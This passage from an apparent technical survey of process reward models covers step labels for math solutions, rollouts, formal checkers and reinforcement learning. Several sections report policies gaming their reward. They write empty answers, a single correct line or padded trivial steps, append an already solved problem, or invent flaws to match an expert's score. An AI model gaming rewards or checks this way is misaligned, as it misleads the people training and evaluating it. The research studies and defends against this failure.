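Their remedy was to filter the solutions, keeping only those where the rollouts and the model judge placed the first error at the same step or both found none. About 40% of the solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on the judge's labels for the full collection, and far better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Using a larger filtered collection, they trained PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters that scored 73.5 and 78.3 on the benchmark. The smaller one also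 beat majority voting at choosing among eight solutions, by 67.6% to 66.2%. The filter adds the judge's assessment of the steps themselves, but it still needs an answer key for every problem.

Researchers disagree about whether to use soft or hard rollout labels. Luo and colleagues got the best results from soft labels, with 70.1% of steps classified correctly against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that giving a correct step a soft label below 1 makes it harder for a PRM to learn the distinction between correct and incorrect steps, and that eight rollouts give only a very rough estimate. The standard error is about 0.18 when the true value is one half. When they required more than one success out of eight to count a step as correct, results got worse as the threshold rose. This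 is probably because a higher threshold labels more of the correct steps on hard problems as incorrect.

### What value is good for

Value is still worth estimating. A solver in the middle of a problem needs to know which line of work to pursue, and a check for errors may not help with that. A solver can write one true equation after another and get no nearer to the answer. This happened in some of the solutions that OpenAI's labellers built up step by step. Wang and colleagues defend their labels on similar grounds. They argue that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded conclusion, so a good step is one with the potential to get there.

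Search shows the advantage most directly. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, adapt the tree search of the Go program AlphaGo Zero to mathematics. They add a small output layer to the language model, so that the same network proposes steps and predicts value. A correct final answer earns $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$, which makes the value of a partial solution $2p - 1$ if its chance of success is $p$. Each simulation goes through four stages:

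1. From the problem statement, the program follows the tree downwards, at each point taking the step with the best sum of average value and a bonus for steps that are likely but little explored.
2. At the end of the path, the model samples several possible next steps.
3. If the solution is now complete, the answer key supplies $+1$ or $-1$. Otherwise the model's own prediction of the value stands in for a rollout.
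4. The program adds the result to the running average of every step along the path.

After the search, the averages become the training targets for the value layer, and correct solutions become training text for the solver. Chen and colleagues repeated this for three rounds, building ten trees per question in each round. They used 15,000 questions with answers but no written solutions.

When the trained model solves a new problem, no answer key is available and a full tree search would be slow, so the model samples a few candidates for the next step, keeps those with the highest predicted value and continues. If all the candidates are correct, a perfect error detector would score them equally, but a value model can still pick the most promising.

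*Credit assignment*, the problem of working out which steps deserve the credit for a result, also calls for value. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues score a step by its *advantage*, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field. In mathematics, where taking a step just adds it to the text, the advantage is the change in value:

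$$A_i = V(s_i) - V(s_{i-1})$$

In the fraction example, step 3 scores $+0.125$, step 4 scores $-0.75$ and step 5 scores $-0.25$. The drop at step 4 stands out more clearly than its soft label of 0.25, which a correct step on a hard problem could also receive. Such a step scores about zero here if it leaves the problem as hard as before. StepWiser, another method in the survey, trains a model to write an assessment of each chunk of reasoning, using training labels based on the relative change in the rollout success rate.

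Progress scores still contain no more information about the result than the final answer does. Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the values come from one fixed model, the changes from step $i$ to the end $T$ add up to

$$\sum_{k=i}^{T} A_k = R - V(s_{i-1}).$$

Ordinary RL on these scores therefore credits step $i$ with the final result, minus a number fixed before the step. If the values are accurate for the policy in training, the algorithm can also credit each step with $A_i$ alone, which gives the same update on average with less noise. So a reward that looks confined to a single step can reproduce the incentives of training on final answers. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such labels.

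When a step's value is estimated by having a weak model complete the solution, many correct steps get very low values. *GLoRe* (2024) tries to avoid this with a *stepwise ORM*, which approximates the expected reward of the best possible policy instead of an ordinary solver. Trained only on synthetic data, this model found wrong steps more accurately than an ordinary ORM. Its predictions were used to locate the first error in a draft, so that another model could rewrite the right part. Combined with a model that rewrites whole solutions, and an ORM to choose among the drafts, this raised a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%. But the best possible policy, taken literally, would recover from any mistake if it could revise earlier steps, so every step would have a high value.

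### Step rewards without rollouts

Yuan and colleagues, and later Cui and colleagues in the training method PRIME, obtain step rewards from answer labels without running any rollouts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes both as learning a PRM through a special form of ORM. The ORM's score for a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ compares two language models, one in training and one fixed as a reference:

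$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant, $y_i$ is step $i$ and $y_{<i}$ is the steps before it. Training pushes the total up for solutions with right answers and down for the rest. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the total splits into one term per step, which serves as that step's reward. With $\beta = 1$, if the trained model gives a step probability 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the step's reward is $\log 0.4$, or about $-0.92$.

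This requires little more than training an ORM, but the answer labels constrain only the total, not how it divides among the steps. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs of this type, called EurusPRM, and both scored about 31 on *ProcessBench*. On GSM8K they accepted only 42% and 44% of the sound solutions. When choosing among eight solutions, they picked a right answer 61.6% and 62.0% of the time on average, less often than majority voting did. But PRIME is meant to supply frequent rewards during training, and a PRM might be useful for that even if it is not good at finding errors or picking answers.

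### Repairs, and current practice

Xie and colleagues proposed one of the 2026 fixes. They first measured the problem on competition mathematics by comparing hard labels from eight rollouts with PRM800K's human labels. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the completer, far below the 86% that Wang and colleagues had found on school problems. Using a larger completer did not solve the problem, as a general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematical model with 1.5 billion.

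Their repair has two parts. First, a language model reads every successful rollout, and if the continuation explicitly corrects the step under test, that rollout counts as a failure for the step. In the fraction example, both successes after step 4 would count as failures, and the step would correctly get a 0. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. This check cannot help correct steps from which the completer never succeeds, because there is no successful rollout to read. For those, Xie and colleagues train a PRM, replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a threshold with that score, and train again, lowering the threshold over three rounds. This works only if the PRM is right more often than the label when the two strongly disagree.

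The PRM's average on *ProcessBench* rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 after the first part of the repair and 57.4 after the second. The final score is close to that achieved with human labels in the Qwen comparison, but well short of the 73.5 that the agreement filter reached with a PRM of similar size and much more data. When choosing among eight solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model, the repaired PRM was only about as accurate as majority voting, at 75.9% against 75.8%. Xie and colleagues did not test it in reinforcement learning.

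Other projects take different precautions. Athena, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey, relies on agreement between a weak completer and a strong one to label steps. BiRM and DuaShepherd each train a PRM with two outputs, one for whether the step is right and one for whether the solution can still succeed. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither rollouts nor the answer key.

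Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs are often better than ORMs for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, provided that reliable step labels exist. In reinforcement learning they find the advantage less clear, and rewards on whole solutions sometimes do better. Much of the current training of reasoning models in fact uses no step labels at all. Yang and colleagues describe the common recipe for mathematics as a single reward for each complete solution, given by comparing the answer with the key. A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples $G$ solutions to a problem and gives solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

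$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25, and each right solution gets a credit of about $+1.73$ while each wrong one gets $-0.58$. This mean is the same quantity as a soft label, computed once from the problem alone instead of after every step. This takes far less compute than running rollouts throughout a solution, but it gives every step of a solution the same credit.

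## Step labels that need no final answer

Rollouts can label a step only if someone already knows the final answer, which excludes open problems and most proofs. Without an answer key, step labels can come from a language model's own judgement, from agreement among many such judgements, or from a program that checks formal proofs. In principle, none of these sources requires an outcome, meaning a final answer that matches a key, but training often still uses known answers or human grades at some stage.

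### A model's own plus and minus marks

A language model gives each possible next token in a text a probability. If the text is a solution with a plus or minus sign after each step to mark it right or wrong, the probability of a plus after a new step indicates the model's estimate of whether that step is right. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Artyom Gadetsky, Maxim Kodryan and colleagues use these probabilities to train a PRM called uPRM.

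Take a solution with $T$ steps and a guess that step $j$ is the first wrong one. The program puts a plus after every step before $j$ and a minus after step $j$. The guess then scores

$$S(j) = \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for a plus and a minus after step $t$, rescaled to add up to 1. The guess that the solution has no error is $j = T+1$, and the first term then drops out.

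The face-mask solution has three steps: a correct first line, the line that puts two days in a day, and the answer 12. Suppose the model gives a plus the probability 0.9 after the first line, 0.3 after the second and 0.8 after the answer, each time with a plus after all earlier steps. There are four possible guesses:

| First wrong step | Marks | Product of probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
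| Step 1 | − | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | + − | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | −0.46 |
| Step 3 | + + − | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054 | −2.92 |
| None | + + + | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 | −1.53 |

The second guess wins, so the method finds the false line although the answer is correct.

Gadetsky and colleagues then score several solutions jointly by joining about 13 marked solutions into one long text and averaging the scores. The marks on earlier solutions act as worked examples for later ones, so a set of guesses scores well if each is plausible in light of the others. A set also scores well if all its guesses are the same, for instance that every solution goes wrong at its first step, because the model continues the pattern. To counter this, they subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the guesses are "first step" or "no error."

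The PRM starts from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that supplies the probabilities. During training it predicts an error position for each solution, and reinforcement learning makes predictions with a high joint score more likely. A bonus for spreading its predictions across positions keeps it from converging on one too early. Once trained, it processes one solution at a time, like any other PRM.

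The training solutions came from PRM800K, without the human labels. The answer key still had some influence, because Lightman and colleagues had deliberately collected solutions with wrong answers. Gadetsky and colleagues state that the Qwen model had never trained on step labels, which leaves open whether it had trained on final answers.

On *ProcessBench*, they compared uPRM with the untrained Qwen model, which judged each solution separately by the formula above. uPRM scored 58.3 to Qwen's 49.8 on school problems, and 39.8 to 26.6 on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The largest gain was in locating errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions, where accuracy rose from 19% to 34%. But the untrained model is a weak baseline here because it marks each step without reasoning about it first. uPRM averages 48.4 over the four sets, while Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, report 52.2 for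 the same Qwen model when it writes a critique. Writing a critique takes far more compute than producing one probability per step, however.

uPRM picked a correct answer 60.1% of the time on average when choosing among eight solutions from a mathematical Qwen model. Nine PRMs trained on human or answer-derived labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguishes them. The largest gain over majority voting was 6.9 points, when uPRM guided a tree search using a 1-billion-parameter solver and up to 256 solutions. Picking the best of 256 finished solutions gained about 4 points. With larger solvers, majority voting was hard to beat.

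### Training a policy on those marks

Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM as the reward in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm credits a solution with roughly its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM from the same model on the same solutions, using the human labels.

A mathematical policy with 7 billion parameters collapsed within 50 rounds of training against the supervised PRM, and one with 1.5 billion collapsed after several hundred. Both ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Both policies completed training against uPRM with no sign of reward hacking. The smaller one then averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on the answer key and 45.8% at its last checkpoints before collapse when trained against the supervised PRM.

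A third policy, a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, hacked both PRMs. With the supervised PRM, it began giving empty responses at around round 30. With uPRM, the hacking started at about round 100, when the policy began to write one correct step and stop. One problem asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$. The policy wrote only that $2n-7$ must be 3 or −3, and scored 0.99. That step contains no mistake, so a model trained only to find mistakes has no basis for giving it a low score. Adding rewards from the answer key on a tenth of the data did not reliably prevent or delay the hacking.

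To see why uPRM was more robust, the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train another PRM on labels that uPRM had produced. With this PRM, the policy wrote complete solutions as a single long step instead of giving empty responses. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, although this test used only one policy.

### Agreement among repeated checks

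If a model makes occasional mistakes when it checks a step, repeating the check and taking a majority vote should remove some of them. Rahman and colleagues built their training labels this way. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked every solution 16 times, for about a million checks in total. Each check gives a reason and a verdict for every step, and the majority verdict becomes the step's label. The program then picks one written check that matches the majority on every step to use as training data.

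They compared this with voting only on whether the whole solution was right, with asking the checker to criticize and revise its own check, and with giving the checker the known answer. From each set of labels they trained two PRMs, one that outputs only verdicts and one that writes reasons first. The table shows average scores on *ProcessBench*:

| How the checker produced the labels | Verdicts only | Reasons first |
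|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then self-criticism | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the whole solution, then self-criticism | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the known answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step did slightly better than using the known answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker who knows the answer tends to excuse flawed steps in solutions that end correctly and to reject sound steps in solutions that do not. The margins are small, and the checker with the known answer does not appear to have used voting, but the comparison indicates that doing without the answer key does little harm on problems like these. Voting on each step also helped without a stronger checker, raising the score from 61.8 to 65.1 when the 14-billion-parameter model checked its own solutions.

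The researchers also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. A single check agreed with the hand labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote of 16 checks agreed on 89%. If each check were independently right 76% of the time on every step, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Some of the gap may come from mistakes in the hand labels, but much of it probably comes from errors that the checks share, which more votes cannot remove.

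These labels are also less independent of later steps than uPRM's marks. uPRM's mark after step 2 depends only on the solution up to that step, whereas Rahman and colleagues' checker is given the complete solution. The checker has no answer key, but it could work out the answer itself, and the solution's ending could influence its verdict on the early steps.

In reinforcement learning, the two PRMs supplied the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The PRM assessed each step and then the final answer, but only its verdict on the answer determined the reward. Over six benchmarks, the policy averaged 34.5% before this training and 43.9% after training with the answer key. It averaged 44.1% after training with the PRM without reasons and 47.4% with the PRM with reasons. On each of the two 30-problem AIME competitions, the best policy solved one more problem than the answer-key policy. It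 still led overall when results were averaged over 16 attempts per problem, with 45.2% against 41.4%.

Surprisingly, a model's opinion of the answer trained the policy better than the answer itself did. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to richer feedback from the written reasons, but the policy receives only a number, so the reasons can help only by changing that number. Lightman and colleagues explain a similar result by arguing that an answer key also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and the same explanation may apply here.

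Agreement was much less useful as a direct reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the policy for matching the most common of its own 16 answers, its progress at first resembled that of training on the answer key. After 150 rounds, its performance collapsed because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

The trained PRMs also failed at first. The policy would attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM gave full marks based on the appended problem. Within 50 to 100 rounds, the reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by withholding the reward unless the response contained exactly one answer and nothing after it.

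Rewarding individual steps led to other exploits. When 40% of the reward was the share of steps marked correct, the policy split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. When a formula divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step. Neither exploit involved an answer key or anything outside the text, so removing outcomes from the labels does not stop a policy from exploiting how its text is scored.

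### Written critiques and a grader for the grader

A PRM is more likely to catch a mistake if it writes out a critique before scoring. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a program to this process. Its PRM analyses a step, writes a short program to test it, and reads the output before giving a verdict. In the fraction problem, where the fourth step is wrongly given as $5x = 6x-7$, such a program could expand $2(3x-7)$ and print $6x-14$. The step's score is the probability the PRM then assigns to "Yes", and averaging over several critiques makes the score more reliable. With this averaging, a 7-billion-parameter version beat the 72-billion-parameter PRM of Zhang and colleagues on *ProcessBench*.

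GenPRM needs no known answers when it scores a solution, but its training depended on them. Zhao and colleagues took 7,500 problems with known answers and ran between 32 and 128 rollouts per step. They then compared the value of the partial solution before and after each step:

$$P_i = \frac{V(s_i)}{V(s_{i-1})}$$

Zhao and colleagues count a step as good if $P_i$ is at least 0.8, because they want good steps to be both correct and helpful. In the fraction example, all the rollouts from step 3 succeeded, but only a quarter of those from step 4 did. Step 4 therefore has a $P_i$ of 0.25 and is labeled "wrong", whereas ordinary hard labeling would have marked it as correct. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model also wrote a critique and a program for each step. Zhao and colleagues kept only the solutions where the model's verdicts matched the rollout labels at every step, and discarded about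 half.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents ThinkPRM, which also reasons at length before giving its verdicts and can use more compute by extending its critique. According to Rahman and colleagues, it matches or beats conventional PRMs trained on many more step labels. It still needs some labels, and Rahman and colleagues count it among the methods that rely on ground truth.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs and ran into the problem that a critique can be wrong even when its score is right. Mathematical experts had scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The grader wrote a critique and gave a score $s'$, and its reward depended on how close $s'$ was to the expert's score $s$. If an expert had given a proof 0, the grader could earn full reward by inventing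 a flaw and also giving 0. The score was in effect the grader's final answer and the critique its reasoning, so the training had the same weakness as rewarding the face-mask solution.

Shao and colleagues dealt with this by training a second grader to judge the critiques. Experts scored a set of critiques for whether the flaws existed and justified the score, and the second grader learned to predict those scores. The first grader's reward then became

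$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required form and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second grader's score for the critique. A correct grade with an invented reason now earns little or nothing. The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in grading, although the second grader was also the one measuring quality. Its own training rewarded it for matching the experts' scores, so it too could be right for a bad reason.

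With a grader in place, a policy could learn to write proofs. About three quarters of its reward came from the grader's score for the proof, and the rest from assessing its own work honestly. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new labels. The program graded each new proof many times and had the second grader check every critique that reported a flaw. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no flaw was confirmed, it received 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgement in spot checks.

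The system therefore needed no answer key and, by the end, no new human grades, although training for both graders had started with expert scores. It also gave each proof a single score, even though the critiques discussed individual steps. Experts judged that its best proofs solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

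### Checking each inference with a program

When a step is written in formal notation, a program can check it by calculation instead of relying on the judge's opinion. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a method that uses two such programs to label steps. One is Z3, which determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. To check an inference, Z3 tests the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true, the conclusion follows.

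Suppose a problem states that $A$ implies $B$, that $B$ implies $C$, and that $A$ is true. The task is to show $C$. A model writes:

1. $A$ is true and $A$ implies $B$, so $B$.
2. $B$ is true and $A$ implies $B$, so $C$.

For the first step, Z3 tests whether $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$" can be true while $B$ is false. They cannot, so the step is valid. For the second, it tests whether $B$ and "$A$ implies $B$" can be true while $C$ is false. They can, so the step is invalid. $C$ is nevertheless correct, because it follows from a premise the model did not use, so a check of the final answer would have accepted the whole solution.

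The other program, Isabelle, checks proofs in a more expressive logic. It normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues ran it once per step and replaced every other step with a placeholder that Isabelle accepts without proof. This checks each step on the assumption that the others are correct, which avoids the convention of labeling every step after the first mistake as wrong. The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them incorrect, from logic puzzles and formal versions of school word problems.

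The PRMs learned from formal notation but also became better at judging ordinary mathematical prose. On *ProcessBench*, Kamoi and colleagues measured the chance that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. Training raised this from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. The gains were smaller when the PRMs chose among seven solutions to mathematics problems, from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen.

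Formal standards can be too strict for informal work. One solution rounded $245/45 = 5.444\ldots$ to 5.44 to find a whole number below it. The rounding didn't affect that whole number, but the formally trained Llama model gave the step a score of 0.68, compared with 1.00 from the untrained model. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) bounds how well such training transfers, based on the checker's error rate and the distance between training and test tasks. That distance compares only the steps, so it misses cases like this one, where the same step deserves different labels in formal and informal work.

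FoVer uses the checker to train a PRM, but the PRM's scores are still predictions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed, much like a learned judge of answers, while a programmatic check tests the step directly. That favours using the checker itself as the reward. For ordinary mathematical reasoning, however, a person or program must first translate each step into formal language.

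*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes the problems with having a model write each step both in words and as a Lean proof, then rewarding the steps that Lean accepts. Models with about 7 billion parameters wrote brittle proofs that often did not match the wording beside them, so a valid proof was little evidence that the written reasoning was sound. Calling Lean during training also slowed the training down. The paper instead proposes a simpler structured format, from which a program extracts the statements to check.

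If the task is to write a formal proof, the steps need no translation. The written steps are the product, and whoever asked for the proof wants every inference to hold. Checking an inference means inspecting that product and doesn't require knowing where the inference leads, so the verdict is an outcome-free step label. An email is different because faultless text may still have a harmful effect on the recipient. Even for proofs, the feedback on each step depends on the outcome if ordinary RL passes a single reward for the complete proof back to every step.

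### What a proof checker cannot judge

A proof checker doesn't test whether a formal statement matches the original problem, so if the translation is wrong, it can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Kamoi and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model translate word problems into Isabelle and filtered out only translations with invalid syntax. In one of their published examples, the formal version calculates a man's age in 2010 by adding $2010 - 2022 + 2005$ to his current age, 57. This gives about 2,000 years, but the statement to be proved is that he was 50.

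Isabelle correctly accepted the line that substituted 57 into this formula and correctly rejected the next line, which simplified the bracket to 83. The absurd premise may not matter much for training a PRM to recognize valid inferences, but it matters a great deal for a policy whose reward depends on proving such statements, because some mistranslations make a hard problem trivial. Someone still has to read both versions to decide whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

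A checker also doesn't measure whether a valid step is useful. A solver may start from $5x = 6x-14$, double both sides, halve them again and repeat this forever without making a mistake. A program can require the last step to reach the theorem, but this doesn't show which earlier steps helped. Identifying them requires an estimate of each step's value, which a person or model that understands the problem may be able to give by reading the step, without rollouts.

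## What happens when a model is trained against a step scorer

Most of the experiments described so far used a PRM only to choose among finished solutions, so its scores did not affect what the solver wrote. When a PRM supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, its scores change the solver, which then writes new solutions for the PRM to score. This kind of training produced the reward hacking seen with uPRM and with the PRMs of Rahman and colleagues.

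### Choosing solutions and training a policy

A flaw in a PRM that hardly matters for choosing among solutions can end up determining most of what a policy writes when the policy is trained against that PRM. Suppose the PRM gives a very high score to any solution that breaks off after a harmless first sentence, and the policy writes such a solution once in 10,000 attempts. If the PRM chooses among 64 solutions to each problem, the flaw can spoil its choice on only about 0.6% of problems. In training, a single update might use 512 solutions, so a broken-off one will turn up about every 20 updates. The algorithm then makes such solutions more likely, so they turn up more often and are reinforced again.

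Training also moves the policy away from the text the PRM was trained on. That text consists of ordinary attempts at problems, and the PRM's scores are most reliable on similar attempts. When the PRM is used only to choose among samples, the samples stay close to that data, but a policy trained on the scores drifts towards whatever the PRM overrates, including kinds of text nobody thought to label.

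Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, used one PRM both to choose among a solver's answers and to train a policy. Their PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K, averaged 57.5 on *ProcessBench*, slightly above the PRM that Zheng and colleagues had trained on the same labels. On MATH, a solver that was right 42.4% of the time with one attempt reached 62.6% when the PRM chose among 1,024 attempts, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. They then trained another 7-billion-parameter model with the PRM's scores as the reward, adding them up in the usual way. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

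### High scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a policy learns from such training. They used GRPO to train a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with PRM scores as the reward. One run used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success, so a solution's reward was its score at the last step. The other used the 7-billion-parameter PRM of Zhang and colleagues, which looks for the first error, so the reward was the lowest step score.

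With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never got more than 3 or 4% of the problems right. It had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. With the other PRM, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. This policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". That sentence contains no mistake to penalize, and neither did the single correct steps that earned high scores from uPRM.

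To see how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions had averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rewording. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but so few answers were right that better reasoning can hardly explain most of it.

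Tests on ordinary solutions gave little sign of this. Rewording those solutions lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so it seemed appropriately insensitive to style. But inserting a false assumption lowered its scores by only 0.15, so it was also too insensitive to logical errors. In further tests, text optimized to raise a PRM's score could do so even on flawed solutions, although some PRMs were much less vulnerable than others.

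The policy was small, and its few training problems were far too hard for it. It could solve almost none of them and was unlikely to raise its score through better mathematics, so almost any rise had to come from the PRM's mistakes. The experiment also lacked a run trained on the answer key, which would have shown how much this policy could learn from these problems. A stronger policy on easier problems may well improve for a while before it starts to exploit the PRM, as the policies in several of the runs below did.

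### The case for checking answers

A program that compares an answer with a key has no learned preferences to exploit. Confident wording, extra steps and a tidy layout don't affect the result, and an empty response earns nothing. The check stays just as accurate without retraining, however far the policy drifts from its starting point. If the answer is a large number or a complicated expression, a policy is unlikely to guess it, so the easiest way to earn more reward is usually to get better at solving the problems.

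The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such checks to train its R1 models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first model, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for right answers and for following a required format, and its reasoning was not scored. Over 10,400 updates, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. The researchers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human ways of solving problems would limit what the model could discover.

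They did not use learned reward models in this training because such models had proved open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them to keep up would take a lot of compute and complicate the process. Both reasons apply to ORMs as much as to PRMs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), in its summary of the R1 report, adds two reasons that apply only to PRMs: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

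DeepSeek's training of R1 illustrates the first problem. The researchers used learned reward models for tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because they had found that more updates with these models could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained against answer checks for 26 times as long.

More recent results also show that answer checks are hard to improve on. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO on answers with five ways of adding a PRM. The PRMs supplied rewards only for problems on which every sampled solution had failed, where an answer check gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Even in this limited role, a supervised PRM left the policy less accurate than it had been before training. Three other PRMs did worse on average than answers alone, and only the paper's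 own method did clearly better.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Answer checks also reward false steps that lead to the right answer, as in the face-mask solution. Similarly, a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 may use the formula for the circumference, $2\pi r$, and get $4\pi$. This matches the correct area, $\pi r^2 = 4\pi$.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce *PRIME*, a benchmark that shares its name with the training method mentioned earlier. They collected several models' solutions to 2,500 problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and had people check them. In 17% of the solutions, the answer was right but the derivation was flawed. A policy may also learn to look for solutions like these. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers encourages models to guess an answer and then test it, because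 this always earns more reward than giving up and the reward does not distinguish a derived answer from one found by searching. The paper has not tested this conjecture in training.

Wang, Guo and colleagues did test a remedy. Their reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer matches the key}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{derivation is sound}],$$

where a general model with 120 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, judges the derivation. It reads the complete solution and gives one verdict on the reasoning, so this is step checking without step rewards. For comparison, they trained the same policies with GPT-OSS judging only whether the answer was right. With the stricter reward, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter policy, and from 43.15% to 47.07% for one with 14 billion. The smaller policy's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 21.0% to 29.6%.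 The larger policy lost almost ten points on one science benchmark, SuperGPQA, while improving on the other six.

On a set of right answers with flawed derivations, chosen to be hard to check, the judge, GPT-OSS, recognized the flaw only 46% of the time. It can also withhold reward from a sound solution. It could still be useful because the reward multiplies its judgement by the answer check. If the judge wrongly accepts a lucky guess, the answer check alone would have rewarded that guess too, and a wrong answer gets no reward whatever the judge decides. A policy therefore gets nothing for writing only a harmless opening sentence. This makes the method safer than a PRM used alone, though it only works for problems with an answer key.

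Cheng and colleagues found that combining rewards can still leave a flaw unpenalized. In one run, which rewarded right answers and gave double weight to a PRM's scores, the policy began to write very long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check. The PRM did not score them lower because its training data contained nothing similar. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving no reward to solutions that a program identified as repetitive did not help much, since the policy learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

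### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Adding up a PRM's step scores can reward a policy for writing more. In the fraction problem, a PRM gave the five steps of the wrong solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20, and those of the correct solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. If the policy adds five true but useless lines to the wrong solution, each restating the original equation, and the PRM gives each line 0.98, the wrong solution's total rises from 3.20 to 8.10, above the correct solution's 4.83. A solution with only a harmless opening sentence might score 0.99.

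| Solution | Steps | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 4.83 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 5 | 3.20 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, with padding | 10 | 8.10 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Opening sentence only | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

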